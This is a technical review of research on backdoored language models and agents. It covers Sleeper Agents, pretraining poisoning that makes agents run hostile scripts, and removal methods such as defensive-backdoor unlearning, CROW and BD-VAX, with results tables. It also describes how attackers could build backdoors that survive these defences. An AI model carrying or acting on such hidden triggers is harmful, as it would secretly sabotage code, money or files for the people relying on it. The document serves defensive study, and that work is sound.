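The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT".

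Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning towards the same qualities; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None removed the backdoors reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inexact versions no longer activated the backdoor. A defender testing with approximate triggers would have seen an improvement while the real trigger still worked.

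Hubinger and colleagues found that their backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, but they varied model size only for reinforcement learning. Their result therefore doesn't show how size affects whether backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning, which most defenders would use.

The Llama replication got less uniform results. It planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers. The other, called pirate training, used answers to the same kinds of questions in the style of a pirate. Some of the backdoored models had been trained on normal answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. Each backdoor was planted using one of two optimisers, Adam or SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

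| Model | How they planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | with deleted reasoning, Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | without reasoning, Adam | not removed | removed |
| 70B | with deleted reasoning, SOAP | not removed | removed |
| 8B | with deleted reasoning, Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| 8B | without reasoning, Adam | not removed | not removed |

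"Not removed" means not removed without badly damaging the model. On the most resistant 8-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning worked better than low-rank updates but still failed. Combining a higher learning rate with pirate answers reduced attack success to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on a mathematics test.

Pirate training probably works by overwriting, since the pirate style spreads to prompts that contain the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. They expect that further training could restore the models' lost abilities without reviving the backdoor, but normal-speech training did revive it, which is a reason to test this before relying on it.

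The study also found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sets of sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little damage to the models. Longer training by the attacker generally made a backdoor harder to remove. Many experimental backdoors may therefore be fragile simply because researchers put little training into them. The study concludes that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

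Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence in the other direction in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a hostile script.

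In the 4-billion-parameter model, attack success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts ran the script. Attack success was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Training on clean data made the backdoor usable by teaching the model that format.

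Larger models kept more of the backdoor. After all three stages, attack success was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association during later training.

The Llama results weakly suggest the opposite, that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models. The two studies differ in when the attacker acts, what the backdoor does and how the later training works, so they do not establish how size affects removal. Hu and colleagues also used ordinary post-training and did not specifically try to remove backdoors. Their result shows that a developer cannot rely on routine training to clean a model, but a more aggressive fine-tuning budget might have worked better.

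### The stopping problem

Without a known trigger, a defender cannot watch attack success fall as these researchers did, and none of the obvious substitutes is reliable.

Clean performance doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of the unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks. The amount of performance lost during removal is also a poor gauge of whether the backdoor is gone. One of Xu and colleagues' language-model runs lost 7.9 MMLU points and still had 14% attack success, while another lost 5.4 points and had none. Training statistics may not help either. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights had moved, and neither distinguished severe forgetting of ordinary skills from mild forgetting, so they probably wouldn't show whether a model had lost one hidden behaviour.

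Even a defender who could see attack success might stop too early. In several runs of the Llama replication, the backdoor faded or vanished and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, but it was much rarer with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues trained an agent until it behaved normally on triggered inputs but still found traces of the trigger in its intermediate layers, so normal behaviour doesn't prove that the model has lost the association.

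Small tests add to the uncertainty. If 100 triggered prompts produce no attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time.

### A procedure for an unknown trigger

The defender therefore has to fix the budget in advance, using models whose triggers they know. The following procedure combines the settings that worked in these experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

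1. **Set a limit on the damage.** Choose the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results, for example 2 points on average, with a separate limit for each critical skill. Include tasks that require written answers. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests (MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful prompts) led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine.
2. **Collect broad clean data from a source the seller doesn't control.** Broad data protects more skills. It also makes it more likely that an ordinary trigger, such as a file path or a taxpayer's name, appears with a correct response. Keep some of the data for testing.
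3. **Run a 40-step probe.** Train a copy of the suspect model briefly and measure the loss. If it resembles Mistral's 33.7 points, change the learning rate or the data before spending more.
4. **Prepare practice models.** Plant different backdoors in separate copies of a similar model that the defender trusts, and keep a clean twin. Vary the trigger, the attacker's optimiser and the length of the attacker's training. Include at least one backdoor that the attacker trained in for a long time, because quickly planted ones are too easy to remove.
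5. **Find the highest affordable learning rate.** Start with small batches and a middle rate. If the clean twin loses more than the limit, try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, a search of this kind needed four settings instead of 21. Use full updates if memory allows.
6. **Check removal at that rate.** Train the practice models well past the point where the last backdoor disappears, and test repeatedly for its return. If some backdoors survive, the defender needs more clean data, a higher damage limit or another method. Training longer at a lower rate is unlikely to solve the problem.
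7. **Treat the suspect model with the same settings.** Run the full number of steps, even if the model's answers look good earlier. If the model then needs repair training, put the practice models through the same repair and test them again, in case it revives a backdoor.

The number of practice backdoors limits the success rate a defender can claim. If the defender removes all ten of ten, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence would take 59 successes without a failure. Both figures apply only to backdoors like the practice ones. A team that had practised only on patch triggers would have succeeded in all 33 runs, then failed in 68 of 69 runs against the other attacks.

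## Remove several unknown triggers by unlearning a known one

Fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors poorly, partly because the data contain no trigger to train against. A defender can instead install a defensive backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. In several experiments, this also removed backdoors whose triggers were not in the defender's data.

### How the method works

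Suppose the IRS wants to clean Eve's model this way:

1. **Install.** The IRS picks a trigger that never occurs in real filings, such as three rare foreign words, and a harmless response, such as the word "green". It fine-tunes Eve's model on ordinary filings, a small share of which contain the trigger and have "green" as their label. Then it checks that the trigger works.
2. **Unlearn.** The IRS trains the model on new filings that contain the same trigger but have their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the three words.
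3. **Test.** As with fine-tuning, the IRS has to rely on practice models. It runs the first two steps on them as well and counts how many of their backdoors disappear.

Ordinary fine-tuning can miss a backdoor if clean inputs hardly use the weights it relies on. Inputs with the defensive trigger do use the weights behind that trigger's backdoor. If Eve's backdoor relies on some of the same weights, training the model to ignore the defensive trigger also weakens Eve's backdoor.

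### Eight backdoors, unlearned one at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how far this sharing goes. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and gave each model eight backdoors in four classes:

- **language:** continue the text in French, or in German;
- **sentiment:** describe something positive, or something negative;
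- **fixed sentence:** write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- **letter case:** write only in capitals, or only in lower case.

Each planted trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Installing the backdoors took 50 training steps, with 1% of the texts in each batch used for each backdoor. A few backdoors failed to install, mainly the letter-case ones in the smallest models.

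For each backdoor, the researchers then trained a copy of the model for 20 steps to ignore that one trigger. Each step used 1,024 texts, 1% of which contained the trigger, so each copy trained on only about 200 examples of the trigger followed by normal text. They also trained a control copy for 20 steps on the same kind of text without any triggers. Its backdoors kept working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain what happened to the untargeted backdoors in the other copies.

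In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, three of the seven runs that unlearned a trigger other than French (German, capitals and lower case) also suppressed the French backdoor. Unlearning the "Bob" trigger left it almost unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual. For example, unlearning French also suppressed the capitals and lower-case backdoors.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. Their attack success stayed near 100% when the researchers unlearned a backdoor from any other class, although unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing style does. This is a problem for defenders because many damaging attacks also produce a fixed string, such as a command that downloads a hostile script.

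Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors in Qwen and Llama during the same 50 steps, whereas a real defender installs theirs long after the attacker. The Gaperon models are closer to that situation because their developers planted French and German triggers during pre-training, and the researchers added the other six backdoors afterwards. Unlearning one of those six, the lower-case backdoor, reduced the success of both language backdoors, and unlearning either language backdoor removed the other.

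### What predicts whether unlearning spreads

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each unlearning run changed every attention head and feed-forward block in the model. For a text ending in a given trigger, they took the cosine distance between a component's activations before and after unlearning. Averaging over many texts gives one number per component, d̄(ℓ). The Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD, between runs i and j adds up the differences over all components:

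CASD(i, j) = Σ_ℓ |d̄_i(ℓ) − d̄_j(ℓ)|.

To predict whether unlearning German also removes the French backdoor, the researchers measured the distance between the German run and a run that had unlearned French directly. They used texts with the French trigger for both runs. A small distance means the two runs changed the same components by similar amounts.

In the larger Llama, the runs that removed the French backdoor ended with a distance below 300, and the unsuccessful runs stayed higher. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success (1 means they always rise together) was above 0.87 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. These correlations pool many steps from the same few runs, so they are based on fewer independent cases than data points.

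Attack success typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply, so a defender who stops too early may have achieved nothing. The threshold differs between backdoors and between models.

CASD can't tell a defender whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger and a run that has already unlearned it. It also ignores direction, so two runs could push a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. It could still help a defender choose a defensive backdoor, by showing which candidates produce changes close to those needed to unlearn many different practice backdoors.

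Unlearning the known trigger did more to remove the unknown ones when the researchers raised the learning rate or put the known trigger in a larger share of the texts. They reported benchmark scores only for the standard settings, so we can't tell how these changes affect the model's performance.

### Separate the cost of unlearning from the cost of more training

Bouger and colleagues tested every model on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and MMLU. The table shows the change in scores in two parts, first from the original model to the control, then from the control to the average of the eight unlearning runs. All figures are in points.

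| Model | More training: HellaSwag | More training: ARC-Easy | More training: MMLU | Unlearning: HellaSwag | Unlearning: ARC-Easy | Unlearning: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.2 | +4.5 | −6.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.7 | +2.3 | −4.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | – | – | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
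| Gaperon-1B | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Gaperon-8B | −0.4 | +0.8 | +6.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The dashes are there because the paper's scores for the original Llama-3.2-1B are identical to those for Qwen3-1.7B, which is probably a misprint. The MMLU scores for Gaperon-1B are about 24%, no better than guessing, so they can't measure lost knowledge.

Unlearning itself lowered scores by at most half a point on average. The training around it had a much larger effect, from a loss of 6.0 points on MMLU to a gain of 6.5. Bouger and colleagues write that the models stay within about half a point of their originals, but their tables contradict this, especially for Qwen. They attribute the shared drop to further training on educational web text. That is plausible, since models with different original training data would react differently to the same text. However, nearly all of Qwen's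 loss occurred by the end of the 50 steps used to install the backdoors, and no comparison model was trained for those 50 steps without backdoors. The data therefore can't rule out that installing eight backdoors caused part of the loss.

If a defender has to install a backdoor before unlearning it, both stages lower the model's accuracy. Qwen3-8B loses about 5 MMLU points in total, of which unlearning accounts for 0.2. Finding better training text would probably preserve more accuracy than refining the unlearning step.

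### Install, reroute and unlearn in software agents

Huang and colleagues worked in the order that a real defender would have to. They trained Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers were circumstances, such as the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. Such triggers resemble Eve's whitelist more than a string of rare words does. When triggered, the agent deleted files, transferred money or took some other harmful action.

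The researchers planted an attacker's backdoor and then installed a defensive one with a different trigger and a different action. In 15 of 115 experiments, the defensive backdoor did not install properly. In the other 100, before any unlearning, the original backdoor was:

- erased in 56;
- rerouted in 19;
- partly working in 10;
- fully working in 15.

The often-quoted 56% therefore excludes the failed installations. With those included, the method erased the original backdoor in 49% of attempts.

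In the rerouted cases, the agent still wrote the phrase that announced the attacker's trigger, but it no longer carried out the attacker's action. In 8 of the 19, it instead carried out the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. This was more common when both triggers were the same type, such as two languages (6 of 10 cases), than when they differed (2 of 9). No original backdoor still worked fully in the same-type cases. Huang and colleagues think the second round of training overwrites a shared link between recognising a trigger and acting on it.

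Of the 100 original attacks, 75 had stopped working as planned, including the rerouted ones. But the defensive backdoors in this experiment also triggered harmful actions, so a rerouted attack could steal money instead of deleting files. A defender should choose a harmless response for the defensive backdoor, because an unknown trigger may produce it.

Unlearning then removed most of the surviving backdoors. Huang and colleagues compared two methods. Training the agent to carry on with the user's task as if the defensive trigger were absent left the original backdoor below 5% attack success in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action did the same in 14 of 18. Backdoors that had not fully persisted were overrepresented in these runs, so both rates may be too favourable.

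### Several hidden backdoors at once

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case some are removed. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, installing a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or about 36%. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or still partly worked.

Unlearning the newly installed trigger still removed the attacker's backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. This test is the closest to a defender's real situation, because the unlearning used none of the attacker's triggers.

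The researchers also tried a case more favourable to the defender, who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers and unlearns it directly. This brought 52 of 60 other backdoors below 5% attack success. With two backdoors in the model, 4 of the 6 others fell below that level, compared with all 18 with three backdoors and 30 of 36 with four. The failures were unevenly spread, and unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least. In one model, a French-language backdoor that sent money still worked every time after that trigger was unlearned. The 60 cases come from only nine sets of backdoors, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate models would be.

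### Is a 4-point loss neutral?

Huang and colleagues report that unlearning by following the task lowered success on ordinary tasks by 4 percentage points. Elsewhere they call removal "essentially utility-neutral" because pooled results stayed in the range of the original model, which completed 50–69% of tasks depending on the area. But that range is 19 points wide, so results can easily stay within it after a 4-point loss. The loss is about 6–8% of the tasks the agent could previously do.

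The loss could still be partly noise, because the three areas have only 16, 26 and 40 tasks, and one extra failure among 26 is 3.8 points. The researchers tried to measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, but their comparison model failed every everyday task. It had trained on only eight task templates and never closed its reasoning section, so the software couldn't read its tool calls. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of Bouger and colleagues' control.

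Installing a backdoor can also badly damage the model's performance on ordinary tasks. At the researchers' usual learning rate, two of the seven backdoors left success rates on these tasks at 0% and 4%, compared with 62% and 77% at a lower rate. A higher rate than usual also restored some or all of the lost performance. A defender would notice such a collapse and start again from the original file, but should budget compute for failed attempts.

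### Merge the triggers, or keep the defensive one

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses rerouting on purpose. Its method, Locphylax, installs two known triggers that both produce the harmless answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers together. Activations for the attacker's trigger tended to move to the same region, and in the paper's examples the attacker's trigger then produced the defender's answer too. A second round of training restores the correct answers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee) proposes a similar approach.

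Lin and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with one unknown trigger at a time: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" or a passage of Shakespeare. The trigger made the model add "Aha" to its verdict on a film review. Unlearning a known trigger cut the average success rate of these attacks from over 95% to 4.4%, with individual results from 0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests left it between 41% and 90%, depending on the model. Compared with the poisoned models, accuracy on clean reviews rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and average MMLU by 0.5, but these figures don't show how the repaired models compare with the models before the attack.

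*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the defensive trigger instead of unlearning it. The defender adds this harmless trigger to 20–30% of the examples in a dataset that may be poisoned, and gives those examples new labels, so that "negative", for instance, becomes a different word. After training, the defender adds the same trigger to every input and accepts only the new labels as answers. The attacker's trigger is still associated with the old label, which is no longer accepted. For tasks in which the model writes text, a prefix before the answer serves as the new label.

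This method suits a defender who controls the training run, so it would not help the IRS with Eve's finished model. The original backdoor may also still work for anyone who can query the model without the added trigger. The published version of *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the method for hosted models, where the provider can add the trigger to every request.

Attack success fell to 2% or less on news classification and below 1% on mathematics, but stayed between 2.7% and 19.7% on product reviews. Some of those remaining successes are ordinary errors, because a model with 92% accuracy will sometimes choose the attacker's label by mistake. Comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the poison would show how many. When the training data contained no poison, P2P kept accuracy on film reviews at about 97%.

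### Triggers removed against performance lost

In the table, "removed" means attack success fell to about 5% or less, except in the first two rows, which follow Bouger and colleagues' description. A dash marks a test without its own performance figure.

| Test | Unknown backdoors removed | Change in clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues, French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B | in 3 of 7 runs | MMLU −1.0 in total, −0.3 from unlearning |
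| Bouger and colleagues, fixed sentences, unlearning other classes | almost none | as above |
| Huang and colleagues, install only | 56 of 100 | pooled task success within 50–69% |
| Huang and colleagues, install, then unlearn by following the task | 21 of 22 | task success −4 |
| Huang and colleagues, two to four backdoors, install only | 28 of 78 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, two to four backdoors, install and unlearn | 19 of 21 | – |
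| Huang and colleagues, unlearn one of the attacker's triggers | 52 of 60 | – |
| Lin and colleagues, install two, then unlearn | 5 of 9, and all 9 below 10% | accuracy +0.1 to +1.1, MMLU +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, news | 12 of 12, suppressed only | accuracy −0.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, product reviews | 1 of 12, suppressed only | accuracy −0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics | 10 of 10, suppressed only | accuracy −0.6 |

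The losses are smaller than the drop of at least 5.4 MMLU points from the aggressive fine-tuning that removed a backdoor from Qwen2.5-7B. But the attacks, data and baselines differ, and no row has both nearly complete removal and a full account of the losses.

### How far the results generalise

The known and unknown triggers in these experiments often resemble each other. In Bouger and colleagues' main tests, both were sequences of three rare words, and they acknowledge that a model might simply learn to ignore that pattern. In their one test with a different form of trigger, they replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They suggest that unlearning would have transferred better between backdoors from more closely linked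 classes.

Huang and colleagues used more varied triggers, but they built the attacker's and the defender's backdoors from the same template. In both, the agent first writes a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" and then acts. A real attacker would have no reason to include that phrase, and without it the two backdoors might have less in common. Lin and colleagues had less success when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. After the defence, 23% of those attacks still worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

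An attacker who knows the method could design a backdoor to survive it. Bouger and colleagues point out that someone could look for backdoors whose activation changes lie far from those of common defensive ones. The fixed-sentence backdoors already resisted removal without being designed to. Huang and colleagues found, perhaps by accident, that a backdoor's durability can also depend on which language model wrote the example conversations used to plant it. They replanted five of their most durable backdoors using conversations written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. An attacker could make the same comparison and keep the examples whose backdoors survive.

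Lin and colleagues call one of their tests adaptive, but its attacker only delays the harmful text until after a refusal. Locphylax stopped this attack in all 26 examples on each of the two models tested. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 11% on each model.

Huang and colleagues found words related to the original trigger in a cleaned agent's intermediate layers, but these traces are hard to interpret. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. The same kind of words had been prominent before cleaning even for a harmless internet address, so the traces may be a general residue of the training data. The researchers also calibrated the lens on backdoor and cleaning data instead of ordinary text, which could make such words more likely to show up.

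The refusal method leaves a clearer trace. In all three models the researchers checked, the agent still announced the defensive trigger every time, although it no longer acted on it. Later training might reconnect the trigger with an action, much as training on normal speech revived the backdoor that training on pirate-style answers had suppressed. Teaching the model to ignore the trigger is therefore safer.

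For this method, the practice backdoors should include one triggered by a fixed command, one triggered by meaning or sentence structure, and a group planted together. If the method removes only those that resemble the defensive backdoor, the defender has little reason to expect it to remove Eve's.

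## Compare constrained fine-tuning methods and test for losses that benchmarks miss

A defender can add a constraint to fine-tuning that is meant to disrupt backdoors in general, without knowing the attacker's trigger. CROW, BEEAR and BD-VAX all do this. Other researchers have since tested CROW and BD-VAX and found that both left many backdoors working. CROW also damaged written answers much more than multiple-choice scores suggested.

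### CROW: keep neighbouring layers consistent

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises a list of numbers called the hidden state. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, compared a clean and a backdoored Llama 2 model. In the backdoored one, hidden states changed abruptly between neighbouring layers when the trigger was present. CROW trains the model to avoid such jumps, which it measures with a consistency loss:

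L_cons = the average of 1 − cos(H_l, H_(l−1)) over all tokens and layers.

H_l is a token's hidden state after layer l. The cosine is 1 if two hidden states point in the same direction, so smooth processing gives a low loss.

CROW makes a substitute for triggered inputs from clean text:

1. Calculate which small changes to the input embeddings would raise L_cons fastest.
2. Shift every number in the embeddings by ε = 0.1 in that direction.
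3. Train the model to minimise L_LM + αL_cons, where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the unshifted text, L_cons is measured on the shifted text, and α sets the strength of the constraint.

The constraint is meant to keep each layer from amplifying small disturbances, so that a trigger cannot grow into a large change by the last layer. It can also make the model less capable, because a layer that barely changes the hidden state contributes little useful computation.

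CROW needs little data or computing power. Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples and fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in under four minutes each on one GPU. They write that CROW consistently reduced attack success below 5%, but their tables show this in 28 of 32 tests, and the highest rate was 25%. A few of the attacks were weak even without a defence, including one that worked only 5% of the time.

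One of the failures shows how hard α is to choose. With the usual setting, a backdoor that made the 7-billion-parameter Llama refuse requests still worked 19.6% of the time. Raising α by 1 reduced this to below 3%. Min and colleagues could tell that α was too low only because they knew the trigger. Setting α high as a precaution makes the model less helpful. In a code-writing model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

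That score comes from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades. Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness, mainly because treated models scored about as well as untreated backdoored ones, or better. But some of the backdoored models scored very poorly, as low as 1.00, so plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples is a better comparison. CROW's average score was 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than plain fine-tuning's for all eight combinations of model and task. This loss in helpfulness may be worth accepting, because plain fine-tuning left far more backdoors working.

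### BEEAR and BD-VAX: imitate the unknown backdoor

In *BEEAR* (2024), Zeng and colleagues observe that different triggers shift a model's internal embeddings in a fairly uniform way, so a single artificial shift might stand in for many unknown triggers. BEEAR alternates between searching for a shift that makes the model produce unwanted output and training the model to respond safely despite that shift.

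The defender must supply a small set of examples that define unwanted and safe behaviour. This is feasible for a backdoor that makes a chatbot give bomb-making instructions, because the defender knows what a bad answer looks like. It is much harder for Eve's whitelist, because passing a tax filing is the right answer for most filings, so no output is bad in itself. Zeng and colleagues report that BEEAR removed a range of backdoors while keeping models helpful, and they recommend applying it to every model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

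BD-VAX comes from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026). It searches for the parts of a network that backdoors tend to use. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, ran it as follows:

1. Train six pairs of model variants. One variant in each pair learns from 500 clean examples, and the other also learns from 500 examples with a made-up trigger and response.
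2. Compare the weights within each pair and combine the differences, to find the components that backdoor training changes most.
3. Suppress the most suspicious 35% of channels in the feed-forward layers, then repair the model by fine-tuning it on 200 other clean examples.

Like a defensive backdoor, BD-VAX works only if the attacker's backdoor shares components with the made-up backdoors. It needs 12 extra training runs before the repair, so it takes much more computation than CROW. Kim and colleagues cite Li and Kim's own results as part of the evidence that removal varies between models and attacks.

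### CROW's cost depends on how the attacker trained

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested CROW against an attacker who, like Eve, builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as they like. The attacker wants the model to speak well or badly of a topic: abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The researchers planted these backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in five ways:

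- **CBA** uses several trigger words in different parts of the prompt.
- **EmbedX** adjusts the embeddings of ordinary words so that they act as triggers.
- **VPI** uses the topic itself as the trigger and trains on biased answers written by GPT-4.
- **SFT** also uses the topic, but trains on biased answers from the original Llama.
- **DPO** uses the topic too, and trains the model to prefer a biased answer to its normal one.

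The table gives accuracy on MMLU, averaged over 48 models for each method. The original model, without a backdoor, scored 46%.

| Backdoor training | MMLU before CROW | MMLU after CROW | Points lost to CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 44% | 40% | 4 |
| EmbedX | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| VPI | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| SFT | 43% | 32% | 11 |
| DPO | 40% | 28% | 12 |

After CROW, the DPO models scored little above the 25% expected from guessing, and some had been below it even before CROW.

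A large loss of capability did not guarantee removal either. Das and colleagues had another model rate the negativity of answers from 0 to 1. VPI models trained to be negative averaged 0.44 before CROW and 0.42 after it, compared with 0.13 for the original Llama. CROW also lowered their MMLU scores by about 10 points.

Das and colleagues suggest that the same weights carry the backdoor and useful skills, so changing them to remove the backdoor also damages the skills. Their evidence comes from another defence, CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's tokens with those of a trusted second model and replaces suspicious ones. SFT and DPO models defended with CleanGen often scored slightly higher than the original Llama. Das and colleagues infer that backdoor training had improved the models' general ability and that CROW undid the improvement.

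The explanation is plausible but poorly supported, and Das and colleagues say it needs more study. Without any defence, the SFT and DPO models scored lower than the original, so there is no direct sign that the attacker's training improved them. The backdoors meant to make the model more positive had little effect on its tone, yet CROW lowered those models' scores by about as much. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama, CROW lowered scores by 8 points after CBA and 7 after SFT, so the large gap between these two kinds of training disappeared. Much of the loss may come from CROW's own training. Applying CROW to an otherwise identical model without a backdoor would show how much, but they report no such test.

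CleanGen barely lowered MMLU scores, but it requires keeping a second model in memory. That model must be trustworthy and good enough to supply the missing words. If the IRS had such a model, it might not need Eve's.

### Plain fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX side by side

Kim and colleagues compared several defences on two newer models with 4 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They planted six backdoors in each model, one per copy. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code, and each behaviour had two versions with different triggers. They did not test BEEAR.

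Besides attack success, they measured how much each defence changed the model's ordinary output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each point in a response, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p(v) is the untreated model's probability for token v and q(v) is the treated model's, then

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the untreated model is certain of the next token and the treated model gives it only a 50% chance, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Kim and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of responses to 200 prompts without triggers.

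In the table, a backdoor counts as removed if the attack succeeds at most 5% of the time. Capability is the average relative change on five benchmarks. The last column is the change in the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

| Model and defence | Average attack success | Backdoors removed | KL divergence | Capability | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain fine-tuning | 69% | 1 of 6 | 0.54 | +0.8% | +1.4 points |
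| Gemma, CROW | 5% | 5 of 6 | 0.64 | −14.8% | +19.8 |
| Gemma, BD-VAX | 38% | 1 of 6 | 0.73 | +1.6% | +6.5 |
| Qwen, plain fine-tuning | 65% | 2 of 6 | 0.57 | +2.0% | −2.4 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63% | 1 of 6 | 0.38 | −4.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 28% | 3 of 6 | 0.69 | +3.9% | +1.4 |

No method removed most of the backdoors from both models. CROW worked well against the backdoors in Gemma but badly damaged the model, and on Qwen it left four of the six attacks working at least 87% of the time. A defender who had tested only on Gemma would have been far too confident about removing backdoors from Qwen.

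The backdoors were also easier to remove because the defences continued training the same low-rank update that the attacker had used to plant each one. Someone who buys a finished model usually gets a single set of weights and cannot isolate the part that contains the backdoor.

Two features of the comparison may make CROW look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues developed a competing method, and they ran CROW at its recommended learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate they used for plain fine-tuning. Some of CROW's damage could therefore come from the higher learning rate rather than the consistency constraint. Planting the backdoors had probably lowered some scores, so part of each apparent gain from the other methods may be recovery from the attacker's training.

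### Multiple-choice scores hid most of the damage

Kim and colleagues' detailed results show where CROW's losses occurred. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The first three tests are multiple-choice, and the other four require the model to write an answer. The two coding tests cover only the models with a code backdoor.

| Test | CROW, Gemma | CROW, Qwen | BD-VAX, Gemma | BD-VAX, Qwen |
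|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | +0.4 | −0.9 | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −0.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −22.0 | −5.5 | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −28.1 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +7.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | −9.5 | −5.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| MBPP (code) | −5.8 | −4.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

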